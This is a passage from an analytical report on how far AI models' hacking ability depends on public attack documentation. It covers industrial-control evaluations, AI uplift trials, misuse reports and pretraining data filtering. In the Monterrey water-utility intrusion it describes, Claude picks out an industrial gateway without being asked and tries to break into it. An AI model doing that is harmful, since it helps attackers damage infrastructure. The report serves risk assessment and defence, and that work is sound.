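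The regression formula from the previous section shows how large this error can be. Suppose that each tenfold increase in documents raises a model's success rate by *b* percentage points, and that each tenfold increase in underlying difficulty lowers it by *d* points. Underlying difficulty here means the time an expert would need without any documentation. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in documents divides the expert's time by 10^*k*. An analyst who compares tasks with equal human times will then estimate the effect of documentation as

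*b* − *d* × *k*

This is because when two tasks take an expert equally long, the better documented one must be inherently harder. With the earlier made-up values, *b* is 10 and *d* is 50. If *k* is 0.2, a tenfold increase in documents cuts the expert's time by about 37 percent, and the estimated effect is 10 − 50 × 0.2 = 0. Documentation would appear to make no difference, even though each tenfold increase adds 10 points.

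The size of *k* is unknown and may well vary between techniques. Researchers could estimate it by giving similar groups of experts the same tasks with and without published guides. Until someone does, controlling for human time will tend to understate how much documentation helps.

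## What happens in industrial control, where less is published?

*Operational technology* (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Most attack tutorials cover information technology (IT), such as office computers, servers and databases. If models' attacking skills come from public writing, they should do badly on OT even when the task is easy. Models did badly in early tests, but they got stuck on ordinary IT before they reached any industrial equipment, so those results didn't test the prediction. Models did much better in later tests, although testers sometimes gave them information that a real attacker would have to find.

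### Is the public record really thinner?

There are good reasons to expect fewer published accounts of attacks on industrial control systems. Most of these systems are proprietary, and *Virtual ICS test bed*, from Iowa State University, argues that organisations therefore can't test their own systems for vulnerabilities. Researchers can't easily experiment on a working plant either, which *ICS-SimLab* (Brown, Pham and colleagues, 2025) calls unrealistic and sometimes hazardous, offering a simulator instead. According to *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), operational technology (OT) is generally too specialised to attract as much attention as IT, and the expertise it requires has often discouraged attackers. Two plants that do the same job may also have different set-ups, so an account of an attack on one may be of little use at the other.

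However, the counts described earlier can't show how large the difference is, because they mostly cover software.

A lot of material on operational technology (OT) is public. Manufacturers put manuals online for their customers, and programmers share code libraries for the common industrial protocols. ISASecure, which certifies industrial products, hosts an open guide covering process equipment, industrial networks, common weaknesses and past incidents. The industrial security company Dragos runs an OT capture-the-flag (CTF) contest with simulated energy, water, manufacturing and transport systems. Alias Robotics, another security company, reports in *Dragos OT CTF 2025* that its own AI agent finished in the top ten that year.

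The record is also growing. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), from the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky, calls that quarter "unprecedentedly dense" with publications about targeted attacks on control systems. But a model would learn little from most such publications. The same team's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity* (2026) lists 163 incidents that victims confirmed in that quarter. Its section on attacks against control systems has five short accounts, which mostly describe the consequences.

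The public record probably contains few working exploits and few detailed accounts of attacks that damaged a plant, but a good deal about how industrial equipment and networks operate. A model that does well on industrial control tasks may be relying on that operational material, so its success wouldn't show that it can do well without documentation.

### Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, called *cyber ranges*, include one for OT named Cooling Tower. No model had completed it when the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and that model also failed, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The same version had completed The Last Ones, the institute's simulated company network.

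The model got stuck on the IT sections of Cooling Tower, and the AI Security Institute warned that this failure did not necessarily show weakness in OT. The Decoder reports in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed on the IT steps.

In May 2026, the AI Security Institute announced that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. To see what this adds, it helps to split the chance of finishing into two parts:

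P(finish) = P(reach the industrial part) × P(succeed there, having reached it)

In April, the model had almost no chance of reaching the industrial part, so the result gave almost no information about how well it would do there. In May, it finished three of its ten attempts. Its observed success rate on the industrial part was therefore at least 30 percent if all ten attempts got that far, and as high as 100 percent if only three did. Ten attempts leave even the overall success rate very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 7 to 65 percent.

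The public record on industrial attacks can't have changed much between the two announcements. The simpler explanation for the newer version's progress is that it got better at the IT steps that had stopped its predecessor, though Anthropic could have added industrial material to its training. The newer version also did better on The Last Ones.

The May result counts against the idea that thin documentation makes OT inaccessible to models, but it doesn't show that documentation makes no difference. The newer version succeeded in 6 of ten attempts on The Last Ones and 3 of ten on Cooling Tower. The weak form of the hypothesis predicts a gap in this direction, but chance could easily produce one of this size, and the two ranges may also differ in difficulty. Range designers also have to understand the equipment they simulate, so they may well choose equipment with good documentation.

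Cooling Tower also leaves out much of what makes a real plant hard to attack. The model started with network access and faced no defenders. Despite its name, the institute's newer Zero Energy range simulates a company network, so the recent successes there don't show how well models can attack OT.

### Tests of planning and of unfamiliar systems

In the largest recent evaluation, the security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps to a specific objective (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). The researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan.

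| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Best three | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest American open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250, far too many for chance to explain these differences. A count of public documents would not have predicted a range from 5 to 90 percent, since all the developers had access to much the same web.

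The test can't show whether models are weaker on OT than on IT, because it had no equally difficult planning tasks for ordinary networks. A plan is also easier to produce than a working attack. Industrial systems can react badly to unexpected commands, so an attacker who learns by trial and error may cause a disruption without reaching the intended goal. However, one of Frenos's founders told Sabin that the software around the models was fairly simple and that better software could have raised their scores.

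The consultancy Booz Allen had models carry out attacks in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that they met every objective in eight scenarios and adapted when blocked. In one case they went from the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. These results would count against the documentation hypothesis only if "unfamiliar" means that there is little public writing about the equipment itself. It may instead mean that the models had no description of that particular set-up.

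*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that Claude could help attackers develop strategies against industrial controllers.

An older experiment shows how much human experts can contribute to such results. In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. They estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. But they had written some of the attack tools in advance, and the laboratory supplied the simulated plant and the expertise. When one of the tools failed, the model switched to another known technique, which Anthropic presents as a sign of resourcefulness. That technique was for Windows,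 however, which is among the best-documented software.

### The Monterrey intrusion

A real attack also provides some evidence. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations and Monterrey's water utility. The security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's material. Dragos then examined more than 350 files from it, mostly AI-written scripts.

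According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker got into the utility's IT network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found an industrial gateway, which links the office network to the plant's equipment, and identified it as an important target. The attacker had not asked about OT and showed no meaningful knowledge of it. Claude then researched the manufacturer's documentation and tried to get into the gateway, but failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had breached the OT side.

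Accounts differ on who initiated the attempt. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), from the water industry's information-sharing centre, reports that the model recommended it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports that the attacker ordered it. These could both be true, and neither changes the finding that Claude recognised the gateway unprompted.

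Dragos concludes that current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities" (ICS are industrial control systems, and OT is operational technology). It found that the attacker's tools used publicly available techniques and that the models mainly saved time. But on its page for the full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, Dragos says that the attacker had no meaningful OT knowledge and that "The AI provided it."

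These statements are compatible if the knowledge was already public. Recognising a commercial gateway and looking up its manual requires no secret expertise, but this attacker apparently would not have done it alone. Dragos worries that far more attackers know IT than OT, and that models may direct those who know IT towards industrial targets. Dragos sells OT monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in this warning, but its reasoning is sound.

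Help Net Security attributes the intrusion's failure to the utility's decent password practices. These are an IT defence, so the attack stopped before it could show how a model would perform against the plant's own equipment. The same happened with Cooling Tower in April.

### Knowing how the process works

Kaspersky's quarterly review suggests that the hardest part of an industrial attack is understanding the machinery. Help Net Security says the review covers roughly forty incidents, most of them ordinary phishing, backdoors and ransomware. The few attacks that reached machinery differed mainly in whether the attacker understood it well enough to break it. Kaspersky's researchers call many modern attempts "either timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security writes that sending a command to industrial equipment has been easy for years, and that the "scarce ingredient" is knowing what the command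 will do physically.

The article contrasts two attacks on targets in Israel. In one, the attacker evidently understood the process at a food plant and destroyed equipment there. In the other, the developers of a sabotage program for water plants had finished the part that spreads it but not the part meant to cause damage.

This second case is weaker evidence than the article suggests. A programming mistake made the program delete itself before it reached its unfinished part. Its developers needed better programming at least as much as engineering knowledge, and current models are very good at programming. Destructive attacks may also be rare because governments fear retaliation and most criminals prefer attacks that make money.

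If Kaspersky is right, though, what matters is knowledge of how industrial processes behave, rather than of security. Textbooks and training courses for engineers explain this. A count of public attack writeups would miss that material and make OT look less well documented than it is.

### Knowing the plant

An attacker may also need details about a particular plant that no textbook describes, such as which label in the control software refers to which pump, what the engineers changed after the last repair, and how the staff respond to alarms. This information is in the operator's files or its employees' memories, so no training data contains it unless someone leaks it.

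A model's ignorance of such site details is therefore poor evidence for the documentation hypothesis. Human attackers don't know them in advance either, and finding them out is part of the task, so site knowledge belongs under difficulty in the earlier regression. An analyst who counts its absence as thin documentation will overestimate how much publication matters.

A model can acquire site knowledge during an attack by reading the victim's files. At Monterrey, Dragos observed that AI helped the attacker adapt quickly to an unfamiliar network. Frenos skipped this stage by supplying information about the targets, so its best scores probably overstate what the same models could achieve from outside.

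Operators may also be giving models some of this information. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by nine agencies from seven countries, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA, accepts that AI can make plants more efficient but warns of significant risks. According to Help Net Security, Kaspersky worries more specifically that industrial firms are putting their OT problems to public models and that the knowledge accumulating there will eventually be used against them.

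A particular plant's details would leak this way only if an employee included them in a question, the provider trained on the conversation, and the model reproduced them for a stranger. Whether the provider trains on the conversation depends on its terms, which may exclude business customers' data. Models recall rare facts poorly, so they are unlikely to reproduce a detail that appears only once or twice in the training data.

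General process knowledge is a more plausible concern. If engineers at hundreds of plants ask about the same kinds of fault, a provider that trains on their questions could collect practical knowledge that nobody has published. Its models could then improve at operational technology while the public record stayed the same.

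## Where does a model add to what an attacker could already find?

Most of the evidence so far concerns capability, or what a model can do. *Uplift* is what a model adds to what a person could do with other available means, such as search engines, tutorials and ready-made tools. Even a very capable model provides no uplift to someone who would have succeeded without it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that judging risk also means looking at whether attackers adopt the models and how much harm could result.

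The documentation hypothesis seems to imply that uplift is small:

1. Models are good at attack techniques with many public accounts and poor at techniques with few.
2. Attackers can read the same accounts.
3. Where a model is good, the attacker therefore had another way to learn the technique, and the model adds little.
4. Where there are few accounts, the attacker has nowhere else to look, but the model is poor there too.

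If this is right, models add little anywhere, and they fail attackers where help would matter most.

The weak point is the assumption that people who can read about a technique can also carry it out. Even the security researchers in the study by Dang and colleagues could directly reproduce only 28 percent of flaws from their public reports, and beginners would presumably do worse. Uplift is a difference between two success rates:

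uplift = P(success with public material and a model) − P(success with public material alone)

The second rate depends on both the attacker and the documentation. The table uses made-up numbers for a model that is much better at well-documented techniques.

| Attacker | Technique | Success without the model | Success with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Well documented | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
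| Expert | Thinly documented | 30% | 32% | 2 points |
| Novice | Well documented | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| Novice | Thinly documented | 0% | 3% | 3 points |

The argument holds for the expert, who gains little either way. But the novice gains 55 points on the well-documented technique, because they couldn't follow the existing tutorials. So even if the documentation hypothesis is true, uplift may be large for beginners using well-known techniques.

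### Time, scale and unfamiliar systems

Success rates also ignore how long an attack takes. For an attacker with limited time,

successful attacks = (hours available ÷ hours per attempt) × success rate

An expert who has 40 hours, needs 8 for each attempt and succeeds half the time can expect 2.5 successful attacks. If a model halves the time per attempt without changing the success rate, the expert can expect 5. The success rate per attempt shows no uplift in this case, even though the expected number of victims doubles.

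Irregular's *Offense at Scale* makes the related argument that models could change which organisations become targets. Many defences rely on there being too few skilled attackers to go after everyone, which Irregular calls "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees may be safe from expert attackers only because they have more valuable targets. If models make the slowest steps of an attack much faster, attacking such a company could become worthwhile even if the attackers use no new techniques. Irregular sells security evaluations and so benefits from concern about this, but the economic reasoning is plausible.

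Models can also adapt a published technique to a system its author never saw, as some did in the tests described earlier. This help depends partly on documentation, since the model has to know the technique, but nobody needs to have written about the particular target. The Monterrey intrusion suggests that a model can also point attackers towards equipment they know nothing about.

### RAND's two studies

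The research organisation RAND has tested uplift directly, in a study that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. Participants attempted challenges that formed three complete attack chains and covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

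AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed the chains. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either.

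A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. Even if all 157 participants were in one comparison, with completion rates near 50 percent, a difference of less than about 16 points would not be significant. If half the participants were novices, their threshold would be about 22 points, which is more than the observed 18. The trial is good evidence that the 2025 models did not let most people complete difficult attacks, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit on easier ones.

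AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. Basic skills are probably the best-documented part of the subject, so this fits the novice rows in the table above. The models' safeguards reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups.

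RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the earlier trial had been given eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only minimally, to deal with stalled processes. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that were out of reach for non-experts in 2025.

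The second study measured capability rather than uplift, because it had no novice participants and no control group. It still provides a lot of evidence about uplift, because the earlier trial measured how people did on the same challenges without AI, and the agents needed very little from their users. But nobody was trying to detect or stop the attacks. The runs were also not fully independent, because in one case a model used progress that a different model had already made.

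As with the other recent gains, growth in the public record is unlikely to explain the improvement from the chatbots of August 2025 to the agents of April 2026. Participants in the trial could ask a chatbot to explain each step, within the limits of its safeguards, and most still failed. The agents carried out the steps themselves. This suggests that difficulty carrying out the steps had held people back more than a lack of explanations. But the models had also improved, so the two studies can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of letting them act. A cleaner experiment would give novices the same 2026 model, half as a chatbot and half as an agent.

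### Which techniques appear in real misuse?

AI companies and security researchers also report on attackers they have caught, and in 2025 these reports mostly described familiar techniques. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found no new tactics and no sign that the company's models had given attackers new capabilities. In one case, a Russian-speaking malware developer had apparently learned nothing from the models that wasn't available from several public sources. This fits the low-uplift argument, but that argument covers only information. OpenAI also found that attackers were repeatedly adding AI to their existing work, sometimes to make it more efficient.

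Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) comes closest to measuring documentation density in real misuse. For each observation of AI-assisted malware development, Verizon counted the known malware programs that already used the same technique. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the 9,897 observations involved a technique used by one known program or none. According to CGTN (2026), Verizon concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", but warned that this might already be out of date. The report's data ends in November 2025.

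Anthropic worked with Verizon on the analysis and later published a longer one, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 observations of malicious activity fitted existing categories in ATT&CK, the catalogue of attacker behaviour. Claude helped mostly with preparation. Of the account holders, 560 used it to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move between systems inside a victim's network.

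Guru and colleagues found that neither technical skill nor the number of techniques used was a good predictor of how dangerous an attacker was. The attacker behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. Unlike them, this attacker had an AI agent link the stages of the attack and run them largely on its own. This supports the view that automation matters more than unusual techniques, but the evidence is partly circular. The risk score includes how much the model contributed, so highly automated attacks tend to score higher.

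Reports from 2026 also describe flaws that had not been publicly documented. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an attacker's exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first such exploit that Google believes was developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many targets, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a group that used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product. Separately, a political activist used a previously undocumented flaw to break into at least four websites.

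These attackers got more from models than copies of published exploits, although the techniques may have been familiar, as with the discoveries described earlier. It is also unclear what the attackers could have done without models. The group that studied the security product included two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company, and Anthropic mostly describes the benefit as faster research.

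Anthropic defines uplift by speed, scale and depth, and considers faster and broader operations a greater danger than new exploits. In one case, AI agents did nearly all of the work when criminals took data belonging to roughly 200 organisations through a single software provider. Similarly, Google later found that criminals and state-sponsored groups increasingly use AI to automate and scale their attacks, according to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026). By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift to autonomous attacks.

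### Why known techniques dominate the data

Verizon's figures are weaker support for the documentation hypothesis than they look, because attackers without AI also rely mostly on familiar techniques. In the incident reports described earlier, about a tenth of techniques accounted for two-thirds of all mentions. Suppose there are ten techniques, one with 91 known malware examples and nine with one each, and attackers seek AI help with each technique in proportion to those numbers. Then 91 percent of requests will involve the popular technique, so the median request will be for a technique with 91 known examples. The result would look much like Verizon's even if models were equally good at all ten. To learn whether AI changes what attackers do, researchers would need to compare AI-assisted attacks with similar attacks made without it.

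Attackers also have little reason to try anything unusual while old methods work. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, and that the median time to fix one was 43 days. Such slow patching also casts doubt on the idea that a model's help matters most where documentation is thin, since many attackers may be short of time and skilled labour rather than secret knowledge.

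Each AI company sees mainly what happens on its own service. OpenAI could not verify what attackers did with its models' output elsewhere. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use several models at different stages, so a company that sees one stage may find only an ordinary programming request. Google, for example, doesn't believe that the attackers behind the exploit it disclosed in May used its own model, Gemini. Attackers can also run open-weight models on their own computers, where no developer can monitor them.

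Detection creates a further bias, because companies are better at recognising patterns they have seen before. If 10 percent of misuse involved unfamiliar techniques, and a company caught half of the familiar misuse but only a tenth of the unfamiliar misuse, the unfamiliar share of its data would be

(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 2.2 percent

These rates are invented, but they show that the true share could be much higher even when the measured figure is below 2.5 percent. Better detection can also create an apparent trend. Guru and colleagues found that the share of attackers with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 percent in the first half of their study to 56 percent in the second, but they acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed.

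The choice of cases also affects the results. Guru and colleagues included only accounts detailed enough to match the activity to ATT&CK, so it is unsurprising that everything matched. ATT&CK's categories are also broad enough for a new method to fall under an old heading. Anthropic's later collection has the opposite bias, because the company chose the most notable and novel cases, which it says aren't typical. Neither collection can be used to estimate how common new techniques are.

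### What depends on documentation, and what on automation

The different kinds of help depend on public documentation to different degrees.

| What the model adds | Role of documentation | Role of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a known technique to a beginner | Large, because the model mostly passes on what others have published | Small |
| Adapting a known technique to an unfamiliar system | Moderate, because the technique needs documentation but the target may not | Moderate, because an agent can test its changes |
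| Carrying out known attacks faster or against more targets | Small once the model knows the technique | Large |
| Finding new flaws | Uncertain, because no account of the flaw exists but accounts of similar flaws may help | Large, because agents can make many attempts |

The rows on explanation and speed have the best support. In RAND's trial, the clearest signs of uplift were among novices at the start of an attack, though the estimates were uncertain. The large change between RAND's two studies came when agents carried out the whole attack, and the 2026 threat reports also emphasise speed and scale. The evidence on new flaws is weaker because it comes from a few unusual cases, and nobody has measured what the same attackers could have found without AI.

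The low-uplift argument is therefore most convincing for skilled attackers who want information about a technique. It is much less convincing for beginners, and it doesn't cover automation. Explanations can bring beginners closer to the level of people who can already use the public record, but they add little for those people. Automation can keep adding to what both groups can do as agents become cheaper and more reliable, even if nobody publishes another writeup.

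## What happens when attack material is left out of training?

If models get their attacking skills from public documentation, models trained without it should lack those skills. The best controlled experiments come from biology and medicine, where filtering left small models with very little knowledge of the removed subject. The most direct comparison in cybersecurity, published by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in October 2026, showed a much smaller effect.

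### How a filter works

Pretraining data contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to use little compute per document. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) combined a word list with a trained classifier to remove biology text that could be relevant to weapons. They tested the resulting models on a quiz about related but harmless knowledge.

A language model made the word list by picking out key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched every training document for these terms. About 91 percent of documents contained fewer than two of them and went into the training data without further checks.

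A word list can't distinguish a specialist paper from a school textbook that uses the same words, so the flagged documents can go to a classifier, in this case a small model trained on 198,184 labelled examples. The classifier estimates how likely each document is to belong to the unwanted subject, and the filter removes those that score above a chosen threshold. Less than a tenth of the documents went to the classifier, so running it took 0.83 percent as much computing power as training the language model.

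The third step is to check whether filtering weakened the model's other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on general knowledge in 53 subjects, ordinary school and college biology, common sense and reading comprehension, and found no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. They also trained every model on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens, by repeating some documents in the filtered models' training. Otherwise a filtered model might have done worse because it was trained on less text.

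Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more attack writeups but also deletes more harmless text. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a collection has a million documents, of which 10,000 are attack writeups, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of the writeups and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. The filter then removes 9,500 writeups and 19,800 harmless documents, leaving 500 writeups. If knowledge follows the log-linear pattern described earlier, with accuracy rising 10 points for each tenfold increase in writeups, this filtering lowers the model's accuracy by only about 13 points.

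Filtering whole documents also throws away harmless text when only a few lines are unwanted. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. They point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents, and that a document filter would have had to delete all of those documents to prevent it. In their experiments on medical text, the token filter weakened medical knowledge as much as a document filter did, with less damage to knowledge of biology. The difference could matter in security too, because useful details about flaws often appear in ordinary bug reports and release notes.

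### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model with roughly three trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas. As this training grew, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, the company removed both but kept the general coding tasks. Moonshot said it did not want open weights to extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026).

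Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the target run code that the model chooses. It succeeds if any of three attempts works. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) gives the scores, including one for a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

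| Model | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% |

Removing the security data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19.0 percent. However, the version trained with the data had gained 57.2 percentage points over Kimi K3, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth.

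That fraction depends on the scale. Going from 80 to 90 percent success halves a model's failures, while going from 40 to 50 percent reduces them by only a sixth. An alternative scale is log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate, which the time-horizon curve described earlier also uses. On that scale, Kimi K3 scores −0.69, the released K3.1 Pro 1.45 and the unfiltered version 2.25. The removal therefore eliminated about 27 percent of the gain, and most of the gain remained on either scale.

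The difference between the two versions could be due to chance. All four scores in the table are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, of which the models solved 7, 19, 17 and 18. A larger test could produce the same percentages, but if there were only 21 tasks, the model solved just two fewer with the material removed. Assuming the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval for that difference would range from a gain of about 11 points to a loss of about 30. The test would need around 100 tasks for a drop of this size to be statistically significant. Even with 21 tasks, the improvement over Kimi K3 is too large for chance to explain.

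The comparison also doesn't fully test the documentation hypothesis. K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, so the removal did not affect whatever K3 had learned about attacks in pretraining. A model filtered from the beginning might have lost much more.

Moonshot removed practice tasks along with the text. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, but the reinforcement learning had included security tasks, and losing this practice could account for some or all of the 9.5 points. Separating the two causes would take four versions of the model: one with both the text and the tasks, one with only the text, one with only the tasks, and one with neither.

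The model was still good at programming after the removal. Moonshot reports that the released version scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Measuring how much the removal weakened the model, if at all, would require the unfiltered version's score on the same test. Outside researchers can test the released weights, but they would also need the unfiltered version to repeat the comparison.

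### Filtering from the start of training

The experiments in biology and medicine avoid the first of these problems because the researchers filtered the text before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strong filter removed every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.42 percent of pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of mid-training documents. A weaker filter used the classifier to keep some of the flagged mid-training documents, which lowered the share removed at that stage to 4.96 percent.

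The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to answer questions without seeing a list of options. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, but these are easier to guess. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent on the original quiz, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

The filtered models remained substantially resistant to relearning the removed subject after 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text about it. Safeguards that developers apply to finished models usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly weakened the safeguards on the comparison models.

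The ten thousand steps used 305 million tokens, only about 0.06 percent of the original training text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat the same experiment as evidence that someone with suitable data could reverse the filter for less than $100. Finding and preparing the data may cost more than the computing. The filter is much more durable than the alternatives, but on this estimate it would hardly stop a determined and competent group.

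The effect of filtering also depends on what the model can read while working. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each of which a non-expert could easily answer with the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models also performed well when given the summary, so they could still use the knowledge that filtering had removed.

#### Larger models

Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, so one might expect the few documents that slip through a filter to matter more as models grow. Rathi and Radford found the opposite. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, with and without medical text, and expressed the effect of the filter as a slowdown:

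slowdown = *C*(filtered) / *C*(unfiltered)

Here *C*(filtered) is the computing power used to train the filtered model, and *C*(unfiltered) is what an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token filtering. Both kinds of filtering affected larger models more.

The experiments probably can't support the figure of a 7,000-fold slowdown. Rathi and Radford increased model size and training text together, which makes computing power rise roughly with the square of model size. Their largest model would therefore have used about 900 times as much computing power as their smallest, so getting to 7,000 means extending the trend line to models smaller than any they trained.

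The other results don't depend on this calculation. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did about as well as the unfiltered model in other subjects. On open-ended health questions, the models with token filtering were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Token filtering was also ten times as resistant to retraining as a leading method of suppressing knowledge after training.

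Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in protein models, which learn to predict missing parts of proteins much as language models predict words. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and the researchers measured the correlation between these predictions and laboratory results. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest when the training data included viral proteins, but by only 0.071 when it didn't. For other proteins, it rose by 0.23 in both cases.

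These results suggest that the effect grows with size because a larger model can learn more from the documents that filtering removes. The filtered model also improves as it gets larger, but more slowly than the unfiltered one.

Even so, Maiwald and colleagues could restore the lost performance on their largest model for less than $80 of computing. The cost rose with model size, so it could plausibly become an obstacle for much larger models. That extrapolation is uncertain, because Kimi K3 is nearly a thousand times larger than any model they tested, and they trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

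Which data was removed mattered more than how much. For models with 650 million parameters, a narrow filter that removed 0.11 percent of the data had nearly two-thirds the effect of one that removed 4.8 percent. The narrow filter covered the proteins on which the unfiltered models did particularly well. This is another reason not to use a document count to measure what a model would lose without those documents.

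### Was Kimi K3 filtered by accident?

Before Moonshot removed any data on purpose, some observers suspected that Kimi K3's training data had lacked attack material by accident. The model scored close to the leading American models on popular general tests but did much worse at attacks. The gap appears in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The evaluation used The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack described earlier, and ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser.

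The table combines their results with figures from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2 was the previous best open-weight model at these tasks.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
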